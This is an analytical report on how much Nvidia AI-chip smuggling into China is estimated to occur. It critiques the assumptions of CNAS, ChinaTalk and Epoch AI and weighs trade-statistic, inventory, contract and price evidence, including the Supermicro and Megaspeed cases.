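The sales range also contains most of the allowance for undetected smuggling. If seventy vendors had each sold the reported average of about 200 chips, they would have sold 14,000 in total, a tenth of the median estimate of 140,000. The three large deals add up to 9,200 chips, so if reporters had documented nothing else that year, the median estimate would imply a detection rate of about 7 percent. Other reported cases would raise that figure, but Grunewald and Fist didn't calculate a detection rate.

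Grunewald and Fist assumed that between one and ten cloud-company fronts each ordered 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99 percent of them. Multiplying these ranges gives 4,000 to 990,000 diverted chips a year. They had little data for these inputs. They reasoned that a front would keep its orders below 100,000 to avoid press attention, and would keep some chips running because an empty data center uses suspiciously little power.

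The estimate gives a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the vendor route on a large scale, a 20 percent chance that they used both vendors and bulk purchases, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong. These weights reflect the focus of press coverage, so they depend on what reporters could find. Vendors are easier to find because they advertise, unlike cloud companies that resell their stock. The later allegations about Supermicro servers and Megaspeed both involve bulk purchases, so 20 percent now looks low, at least for 2025.

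Grunewald and Fist also counted Chinese online listings as supporting evidence. They found 57 listings for servers, averaging about 1,200 chips where the seller gave a quantity, and 75 for individual cards, averaging about 400. Multiplying gives 98,400 chips, and they report about 100,000. But the quantities came from only some of the listings on one of the three platforms. The total also counts chips on offer in December 2024, which could be more or fewer than the number smuggled in a year.

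In 2023, the same two researchers gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. CNAS (2023) described simulated results ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips per year. The researchers' newer median for 2024 is eleven times as high as their 12,500 figure, and several newspapers investigated the trade between the two estimates. Since both figures refer to the same year, growth in smuggling can't explain the difference, which shows how strongly such estimates respond to reporting.

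Published ranges for the 2024 estimate also differ. CNAS gives a range of 10,000 to "several hundred thousand" in its summary, without a probability. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000 in its text and 17,000 to 772,000 in a table, while ChinaTalk gives 17,500 to 780,000. Rounding and random variation between simulation runs could explain the differences among the 90% intervals. CNAS's figure of 10,000 may be a looser description of the same distribution, and it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's lower limit.

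### One new case and a higher total

The ChinaTalk estimate must have appeared in March or April 2026, although Epoch AI dates it to April 2025. It includes the charges against Supermicro employees, which prosecutors announced in March 2026, and Epoch AI published its report at the end of April 2026.

ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, counted each of the 140,000 chips for 2024 as one H100-equivalent. Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third were older, weaker chips, and their estimate comes to 103,000 H100-equivalents under Epoch AI's conversion. Zakaria's simulation for 2025 had a median of 312,000, which brought his total for the two years to 452,000.

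The limits of his interval are the sums of the limits for the two years (17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500 and 780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000). This gives a true 90% interval only if the errors in the two years' estimates are perfectly correlated. If the errors are even partly independent, they sometimes cancel, and the interval should be narrower. Adding the medians is also slightly wrong, because the median of a sum of skewed quantities is usually higher than the sum of their medians. When Epoch AI combined the chip counts for the same two years, it got 378,000, although the medians add up to 352,000.

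Before the Supermicro charges, Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000. He then raised the lower bound in his simulation, and the median rose by 30 percent. The charges concerned past shipments, so only the available information had changed. An estimate that fully allows for undetected smuggling already includes some cases like this one. It should rise when a new case is bigger than expected and fall when prosecutors find less than expected. An estimate that rises with every new case and never falls is only tracking the detected count.

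Zakaria put China's total computing capacity, including chips it makes, imports legally or rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. As a cross-check, ChinaTalk estimated in a companion article how much capacity Chinese companies need for their AI work and arrived at nearly the same number. The match is weak evidence for the smuggling estimate, because halving or doubling the smuggled amount would change the total only to about 2.6 or 3.3 million, well within Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

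### From 282,000 alleged to 530,000 estimated

Epoch AI's diversion estimate treats detection explicitly. In simplified form, it is:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that reached China × accuracy of reports / detection rate

The twelve cases described earlier involve an alleged total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts the two largest cases individually. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors describe $2.5 billion in servers but explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. Other passages in the indictment suggest that most of the servers did, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips. Because many allegations are unproven, it then applies a general accuracy factor with a median of 80 percent and a 90 percent interval of 61 to 94 percent.

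Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the model. Taking the midpoint for each of the two large cases gives about 106,000 H100-equivalents from Supermicro and 55,000 from Megaspeed. The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of about 190,000. The accuracy factor reduces this to about 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives about 610,000. The table shows the result for other detection rates.

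| Assumed detection rate | Total in H100-equivalents (rough arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gave a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The reconstruction would match that median if about 165,000 remained after the case discounts, instead of 190,000. The interval is only slightly wider than the range in the table, so the assumed detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

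Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. The note may be closer to what the simulation used, because the stated median of 24.5 percent matches a lognormal distribution with an interval of 10 to 60 percent. An interval of 10 to 80 percent would have a median of 28 percent. The discrepancy matters mainly at the low end of the estimate, where a 60 percent rate gives 255,000 and an 80 percent rate gives 190,000.

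Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion estimate doesn't support that much confidence. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the estimate implies about a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

### A rate from tax evasion and fraud

Epoch AI explains its median by pointing to detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considers these crimes closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It doesn't name the studies behind the two figures, which makes them hard to apply because a rate could be the share of offenders caught or the share of money traced, and the two can differ greatly.

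The comparison with fraud has some merit because chip smugglers also use fake contracts and front companies, and their purchases leave invoices and bank transfers. Nvidia also has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, so most smuggled chips originate with Nvidia and its partners.

But tax authorities receive returns every year and large companies have auditors, while nobody routinely examines what a Malaysian server buyer does with its stock. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement limit its investigations inside China. They add that sellers have a reason not to look closely, because criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. These facts suggest a detection rate below 25 percent, but they aren't enough to estimate how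 far below.

Epoch AI's better argument is that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. Suppose a smuggler plans 20 shipments, faces a 2 percent risk of being caught on each, and stops when caught. About a third of such smugglers are eventually caught. If every arrest reveals all of the smuggler's shipments, about 20 percent of all shipments come to light, ten times the 2 percent that officers intercept.

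Catching a company that ships once and closes reveals no earlier shipments, so smugglers who use a new front company for each order can keep their detection rate close to the interception rate. An arrest may also expose only part of a scheme, as the gap between $510 million and $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case shows.

Smuggling cases also take time to become public. Epoch AI notes that officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company in the Supermicro case long before prosecutors announced charges. If investigators eventually uncover 33 percent of smuggling, but only half of those cases were public by April 2026, the right rate for that month is about 17 percent. The rough total would then be about 930,000 instead of 460,000. A detection rate from a field where investigators have had decades to finish their cases will be too high for shipments made last year.

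A single rate also hides differences between large and small schemes. Of the 153,000 H100-equivalents left after the discounts, about 129,000 come from the two largest cases. If investigators uncover half of the capacity moved by large schemes but only 10 percent of that moved by small ones, the estimate is 129,000 / 0.5 + 24,000 / 0.1, or about 500,000. Lowering the rate for small schemes to 5 percent raises the total by nearly half, to about 740,000, even though those schemes account for less than a sixth of the 153,000.

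The share of large schemes that investigators find depends partly on luck. If each scheme had a 25 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding exactly two would be 21 percent with four schemes and 16 percent with fifteen. Investigators would have found half of the schemes in the first case and 13 percent in the second. Epoch AI's wide range has to account for this luck as well as uncertainty about how good the investigators are, which is one reason to give the range more weight than its median.

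### The resale model and the blend

Epoch AI's resale estimate starts from the vendor model by Grunewald and Fist. It keeps their range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer reports that year counted vendors. Widening the range is sensible because having fewer reports then makes the estimate less certain without making the trade look smaller.

Epoch AI also changes how sales vary, giving each vendor its own randomly drawn volume and adding a shock that affects all of them. If every vendor sold the same randomly drawn amount, one extreme draw would shift the whole market and make the range of estimates too wide. Fully independent draws would make it too narrow, because large and small sellers would largely cancel out. For April to July 2025, when the H20 ban was in force, Epoch AI raises the upper end of annual sales per vendor to 40,000 chips. The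 *Financial Times* had reported that a seller called Gate of the Era moved almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

Some buyers bypass this market and arrange imports themselves. To account for them, Epoch AI assumes that vendors and brokers handle 82 percent of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57 to 96 percent, and divides its estimate by that share. This raises the estimate by 22 percent, while a share of 57 percent would raise it by 75 percent. Epoch AI assumes a high share partly because every known diversion went through middlemen. But it also says that reporters have more trouble finding schemes without middlemen, so the known cases are poor evidence of how common such schemes are.

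The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. In principle, it could provide a detection rate to replace the one borrowed from tax evasion. Dividing the 153,000 from the diversion cases by the median gives an implied detection rate of 22%, and dividing by the limits of the interval gives 67% and 7%. These figures are close to the ones Epoch AI assumed, and they would be good evidence for its rate if the resale estimate came from independent information.

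The information overlaps, however, because five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists. They account for only about 3 percent of the alleged diversions, but three of them are the deals of about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips that Grunewald and Fist used to justify a high upper limit on sales. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the chips the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 may also have come from servers in the Supermicro case. Intensive reporting on one smuggling network can therefore raise both estimates.

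To combine the estimates, Epoch AI averages random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion. It appears to treat their errors as independent, since independent draws weighted 60 to 40 reproduce its median of 660,000 and come close to its interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. With the same weights but fully correlated errors, the median would be about 600,000 and the interval about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably partly correlated, which would make the published interval too narrow even if every input is right.

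The combined median is closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight in the average. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging draws from them pushes the median up.

Agreement among the three published estimates is also weaker support than it looks, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI says the CNAS model strongly inspired its own resale model. If CNAS set the upper limit on vendor sales too high, all three totals are too high.

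China's share in Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips now depends partly on the assumed detection rate, because Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to that data on April 30, 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* still listed the April estimate.

### What Nvidia disputes

There is evidence that AI chips have been smuggled into China, although Nvidia has rejected much of it. In one of Epoch AI's cases, a plea deal supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached the country. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that restricted Nvidia chips are still arriving, including through university purchases. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". She contrasted this with allegations involving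 $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips and $510 million worth of diverted servers.

After the Supermicro charges, Nvidia took a narrower position. It called diversion "a losing proposition" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). The lack of support could make smuggled chips less useful and discourage some buyers, but it doesn't show how many chips were smuggled.

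Other denials concern particular stories. Fortune reports that Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales" the AI company Anthropic's account of smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia also rejected an unverified report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training models on smuggled chips (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). Its regional head denied that Latin America was a corridor to China (Patrick, *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling*). None of these stories is among Epoch AI's twelve cases, so the diversion estimate would stay the same even if Nvidia were right about all of them.

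At a 25 percent detection rate, the rough total falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 if none of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China, and rises to about 790,000 if all of them did. Dividing by that rate multiplies any error in the Megaspeed count by four, so tracing those chips would improve the estimate more than finding several new cases of ordinary size.

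## What do trade statistics, inventories and prices show without surveillance?

Customs offices count imports to collect duties, banks list collateral to protect their loans, and traders quote prices to find buyers. Hiring more investigators doesn't by itself change these records, so they are a possible check on the count of detected shipments. But the records mostly describe lawful trade, and an analyst has to work out how much of any anomaly is due to smuggling.

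### One shipment, two customs offices

Mirror statistics are two countries' separate records of the same trade. When a server moves from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026 and said the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

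Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because smugglers have more reason to deceive Malaysian customs officers, who can seize the servers, than Chinese ones, who don't enforce American export controls.

At about $280,000 per server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips if each server held eight. That price comes from an American case in which 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If the Chinese import values include a smuggler's markup of 50 percent, the estimate drops to about 61,000 chips.

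Several innocent causes can produce a gap like this, and each has its own test.

| Innocent cause | How it creates a gap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | Import values usually include them and export values don't | Compare weights or numbers of servers instead of dollars |
| Origin rules | China records where the goods were made, Malaysia where it thinks they are going | Add Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, then check what those ports sent on to China |
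| Re-exports and transit | Export figures may leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone | Compare with cargo records from the zone |
| Broad product codes | Laptops and AI servers share a code, and two offices may classify one machine differently | Compare value per kilogram, and compare totals for all electronics |
| Timing | Goods leave in December and arrive in January | Shift one series by a month |

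Freight can't explain much of the gap, because it would have to make up 84 percent of the import value to explain all of it. Adding 10 percent for freight raises Malaysia's figure only from $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion.

Origin rules are a more serious problem because Malaysia makes servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Taiwan's Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor, Malaysia, in 2023. Supermicro's new Johor plant began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If a distributor in Hong Kong buys ordinary Malaysian servers and resells them in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. The two records differ even though both declarations are accurate, and the gap grows as the factories expand.

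The same rule can hide smuggling. If the importer truthfully declares the origin of a server assembled in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia, the server should appear in China's statistics as an import from Taiwan, and it would not appear in the Malaysian gap.

Product codes add to the uncertainty because the international heading for computers, 8471, covers laptops as well as servers. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to sort ten-digit American codes into AI-related and other goods, and finds that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Chinese and Malaysian data can't be compared at that level of detail, since countries share only the first six digits of their codes and define the rest themselves. Value per kilogram is a fair substitute. An eight-chip server at the price above comes to about $2,000 per kilogram, while a laptop seldom exceeds a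 few hundred dollars.

Comparing totals for all electronics can also catch false declarations. If exporters declare servers as electrical components, as in the airport seizures described earlier, Malaysia should record more component exports to China than China records as imports from Malaysia. A surplus of components that matches the shortage of servers would be much better evidence of smuggling than the shortage alone. This match would appear only if the exporters falsified the description but not the value.

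Totals over several years can also mislead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, the mirror gap between the United States and China sums to just 1.3 percent for 2018 to 2024, but that total hides a structural break. Epoch AI's figure covers two years in which both the rules and Malaysia's factories changed, so monthly data would be more informative.

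New rules can also change the gap, even if the flow stays the same. For example, exporters might send $100 million of servers from Malaysia to China every year, all of which the importers declare. If the exporters declare $60 million while no permit is needed, the gap is $40 million. If they declare only $10 million once Malaysia requires permits for American AI chips, as it has since 2025, the gap grows to $90 million. More of the trade now counts as smuggling under Malaysian law, but the same number of servers reaches China. A Chinese crackdown would shrink the gap, because importers would start hiding the goods too.

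Revised customs codes can also break the series. Governments update the shared six-digit codes about every five years, and the next edition is due in 2028. If one country moves AI servers to a new code before the other does, a gap will appear on the date of the change. An analyst can guard against this by adding up all the codes that servers could fall under, but the total will then include more laptops.

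On the previous leg of the journey, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*), and $2.74 billion in April (Tom's Hardware, *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*). The total for those two months exceeds everything China recorded from Malaysia in two years. The surge by itself is weak evidence of smuggling, because companies were building data centers in Malaysia and buyers were stockpiling before an American rule due to take effect in May.

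Nvidia's sales by country are even weaker evidence of where chips go. Its Singapore revenue, just under $24 billion in one fiscal year, covers sales to customers with a billing address there. Nvidia says it ships the products elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan but not to China (NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter'*).

### Chips made minus chips traced

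Another approach is to add up all the AI chips ever made and subtract those with a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how countries could enforce an AI treaty, does this with Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

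The 1.12 million probably includes no smuggled chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report lists allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which it describes as about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. That puts the lawful total at a little over 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The match suggests that the 1.12 million is the lawful total, and that the paper's "chips" are H100-equivalents. Any smuggled chips would then be included in the 3.36 million.

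Most of that group is there because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers only the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers. A university in Germany or a small cloud company in Texas therefore falls into the remainder even if it bought its chips openly. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster and do not estimate how many chips were smuggled.

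The subtraction also magnifies errors. If the estimate of total production is 5 percent too high, the remainder includes a million chips that don't exist, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China. An error of that size is quite possible, because Epoch AI relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. If a Singaporean company buys 1,000 chips and secretly sends them to Shanghai, the sales data will still list them under that company.

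A growing remainder isn't evidence of growing smuggling either. If production doubles and analysts still fail to trace 22 percent of it, the remainder doubles too. If analysts then work harder and trace more small owners, it shrinks. The remainder therefore also depends on collection effort, but more effort makes it smaller rather than larger.

In principle, covert shipments could instead be estimated by subtracting lawful imports and domestic production from the total number of AI chips in use in China. Lawful imports are partly known. Epoch AI puts China's purchases of the H20 before the chip's April 2025 ban at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips in use is not known. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese computing systems include only verified systems and are lower bounds. Subtracting lawful chips from such a count could give a negative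 number even if smuggling were heavy.

### More chips than a buyer can use

The balance works better for a single company, because someone can visit its buildings. In the Megaspeed case described earlier, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia counted the equivalent of 86,000 when it took inventory. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the import figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. More than half of the hardware was from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, but Nvidia's visiting staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips.

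These figures are hard to reconcile. If more than half of the chips were Blackwells, Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older ones. But an inventory of 86,000 with only a few thousand Blackwells would include roughly 80,000 older chips, at least 12,000 more than the company had imported. Perhaps "more than half" refers to the chips' value, or the staff who saw the Blackwells visited only some of the sites. Megaspeed may also have bought chips through other channels. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 50,000 is a rough estimate of the number missing.

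Timing could explain part of it. The import total runs through November 2025 and includes a batch from the month before, and new servers can sit in a warehouse for weeks before installation. Comparing serial numbers in the import records with those in the data centers would settle the question, and would also reveal any chips Megaspeed imported for other companies.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in mid-2025 and says it stopped selling to the company. After that, between October 2025 and February 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received hardware worth more than $800 million, mostly listed as containing Blackwells (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*). Adding this figure to the earlier total would count October and November twice. The figure also can't show how many chips left Malaysia, because nobody has published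 a later inventory.

Vedomosti's *Nvidia планировала продать чипы связанной с Megaspeed фирме* (2026) reports that Megaspeed called the accusations of illegal transfers unfounded on November 15, 2026. Megaspeed has since said it is conducting an internal investigation. Nvidia says its block remains in place but hasn't explained the shipments. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on December 1 that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, after denying for years that diversion was happening. His admission settles whether any diversion took place, but doesn't establish that Megaspeed's missing chips were part of it.

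The news site The Information made a much larger allegation, that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips to China. Outlook India notes that Reuters could not verify the report. The figure is nearly twice Megaspeed's recorded imports, and the reported chips were H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas the missing chips appear to be mostly Blackwells. If the report is right, most of the 240,000 chips must have come through other importers or through shipments not recorded in the customs data.

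The other big discrepancy is between a buyer's purchases and its capacity. American prosecutors allege that "Company-1", the front company in the Supermicro case, bought more servers than it could have stored or used. Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*.

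Electricity gives a rough check on the prosecutors' claim. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so 80,000 chips would need at least 80 megawatts, and probably more because Blackwells draw more power. In 2024 OBON announced plans to put Nvidia servers in a small data center in Bangkok, according to World Journal's *泰AI國家隊涉入 美超微伺服器內含Nvidia晶片走私中 阿里巴巴為客戶之一*. If that site had 5 megawatts of power, it could have run about 5,000 chips, a sixteenth of the total.

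A shortage of power shows that the buyer wasn't running the chips itself, but not where they went. OBON could have rented space elsewhere or resold servers lawfully within Thailand. World Journal cited sources who said OBON supplied servers to Siam AI, a Thai cloud company. Siam AI says it had no part in smuggling and imports chips only for its own use. Reuters could not reach OBON. Alibaba denied any business ties with OBON or Supermicro and said its data centers have never used banned Nvidia chips. When Bloomberg's report appeared in May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing.

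In spring 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, a think tank researcher, that the company checked whether customers had enough power for the chips they bought (The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*). If sellers recorded the results for every large buyer, analysts would have a measure of excess purchases that doesn't depend on who is under investigation. But a front company could still present a lease on a data center it never intends to fill.

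### Contracts, invoices and shipping records

Some trade records list restricted chips by name. C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, equal to 0.4 percent of the mirror gap for Malaysia alone. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

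One company accounted for $8.7 million of trade on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is about 65 percent of the three-year total, so any trend in dollar value mostly reflects that day. Some of the high-value records lacked weights or freight costs and listed suspiciously round values. But Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so chips can be sent there from Taiwan for legitimate reasons.

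An earlier search shows how much the result depends on who is searching. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments worth $642,060. C4ADS found eight times as many shipments, with 21 times the total value. Both searches used customs records that weren't created to catch smugglers, but they covered different countries and periods, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in smuggling.

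C4ADS also read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Sellers often included the chips in large orders with many other products. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives examples that include four A100s for a state research institute and a maritime university's not-yet-awarded tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards.

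The date of a contract doesn't show when the chips entered China. The A100 and A800 were both legal to sell there at first, so a reseller may have supplied old stock that was imported lawfully. This explanation fails for the most powerful Blackwell chips, such as those in Nvidia's GB300 systems, because exporting them to China has always required a license.

Loan and tax records have also revealed restricted chips. A company in Shanghai pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a $14 million bank loan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg used the rack's serial number to trace it to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, which confirmed that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with the required permits and a signed promise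 not to resell it to restricted destinations (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)). Chinese tax invoices showed that another company, Sharetronic, had sold about 300 servers with banned chips to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*.

The bank would have listed its collateral whether or not anyone was investigating smuggling, but the public learned of the rack only because reporters went through the files. A count of such finds therefore also depends on detection, and it will grow as more reporters learn where to look. To measure a trend, an analyst would have to search the same register with the same terms for every year, and note when the register started or stopped publishing certain documents. Even then, the count would drop if sellers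 learned to leave the chip's name out of the contract.

### What a price premium can mean

Smuggled chips cost more in China than the same chips cost abroad, and the difference covers the smuggler's risk, expenses and profit. If enforcement stops more shipments, smuggled chips should become scarcer and more expensive. An analyst could therefore use price changes to learn about the flow without counting shipments.

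However, only scattered prices are public, and they don't form a series for 2025 and 2026. The table draws on three deals in Epoch AI's list and on server prices from a July 2025 *Financial Times* investigation, as reported in TweakTown's *$1 billion NVIDIA AI GPU black market smuggling ring unveiled by investigation*. The deals include servers as well as chips, and the last row assumes eight chips per server.

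| Seller | Chips | Maker's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Resale ÷ maker's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | $25,000 | $51,500 | 2.1 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $37,500 | $47,900 | 1.3 |
| "William" | 2,400 | Not reported | $50,000 | Unknown |
| Distributors, July 2025 | Sold by the server | Not reported | $61,000 | At least 1.5 |

The resale prices in the first three deals are within 8 percent of each other. The premiums differ widely mainly because the reported maker's prices differ by half. The fall from 2.1 to 1.3 probably reflects differences in server configuration or in how each source estimated the original cost, rather than easier smuggling. The last row is higher at least partly because it includes newer and faster chips.

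Even a perfect price series would be ambiguous, because the same price change can accompany more smuggling or less.

| What changes | Gray-market price | Smuggled flow |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement gets tougher | Up | Down |
| Chinese companies want more computing power | Up | Up |
| More chips arrive lawfully | Down | Down |
| Smuggling gets cheaper or safer | Down | Up |

To estimate quantity from price, an analyst needs to know how buyers respond to price changes. If purchases are inversely proportional to price, a 25 percent price increase cuts the flow by 20 percent (1 / 1.25 = 0.8). But if Chinese companies also become willing to buy 50 percent more chips at any given price, the flow grows by 20 percent (1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2). AI companies' demand for chips has grown so quickly that assuming it stayed constant for even a year would be a serious mistake.

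Legal supply also changed abruptly. According to Epoch AI, demand for gray-market chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but Epoch couldn't tell whether demand recovered after China restricted H20 imports. Vedomosti reports that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 800,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Few of them had arrived by summer. But approvals can lower the gray-market price before any chips arrive, because a buyer who expects a licensed H200 in three months has less reason to pay a smuggler's premium today.

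Rental prices for computing power are even less direct evidence of smuggling. A Chinese company that can't buy chips can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, which limits how much it will pay for smuggled chips. In November 2026, data centers across Asia rushed to sell spare capacity to American customers and rental rates fell sharply, according to Freedom Bunker. The new American rule on remote access is enough to explain the drop, since it threatened to cut off many of the data centers' Chinese customers.

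That drop in rents could coincide with more smuggling. Chinese companies that lose their rented capacity may look for chips at home, pushing up the gray-market price in Shanghai while rents fall in Johor. Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which reduces smugglers' supply and could raise the gray-market price further. Data center operators with idle chips also have a new reason to sell them.

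## What can be done when no record of surveillance effort exists?

Analysts can seldom tell from trade records and prices whether covert chip shipments rose or fell, so they usually have to go back to the list of detected shipments. That list rarely comes with collection records, the logs of where, when and how officials looked. Five methods can partly make up for the missing logs, but each relies on an assumption about surveillance that the analyst must be able to defend.

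### Counting what else the officers found

A comparison series is a count of something else that the same surveillance finds. Suppose customs officers at an airport find 20 shipments of AI chips one year and 60 the next, while their finds of other contraband rise from 200 to 500. If the officers found 2.5 times as much contraband only because they searched more, the extra searching should have raised chip finds by the same factor:

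growth in the flow = growth in chip detections ÷ growth in the comparison series = 3 / 2.5 = 1.2

The remaining factor of 1.2 suggests that chip smuggling grew by 20 percent. This assumes that smuggling of the other goods stayed level and that the new effort raised the detection probability for both in the same proportion. If a new tobacco tax had increased smuggling of the other goods by a quarter, extra searching would explain only a doubling of those finds, and the chip flow would have grown by half. But if the officers had also taken a course on recognizing servers that made them 20 percent more likely to spot one, the estimated growth would disappear. With counts of this size, chance alone gives the factor of 1.2 a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 2.0.

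Conservationists use a version of this method for elephants. Rangers on patrol record the carcasses they find and whether poachers killed each animal, and a CITES program called Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE) collects the results. Records of how far the rangers walked are very patchy, so Burn, Underwood and Blanc (2011), in *Global Trends and Factors Associated with the Illegal Killing of Elephants*, used the share of carcasses that were illegal kills. If rangers patrol twice as much, they should find twice as many carcasses of both kinds, so the share stays the same. They applied this to 6,337 carcasses from 66 sites in Africa and Asia, and could even include a Kenyan site that relied on informants instead of patrols.

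However, the poached share of carcasses understates growth in poaching. If rangers find 100 elephants that were poached and 100 that were not, and poaching then doubles, the share rises only from 50 to 67 percent. The ratio of poached to non-poached carcasses doubles from 1 to 2, matching the growth in poaching.

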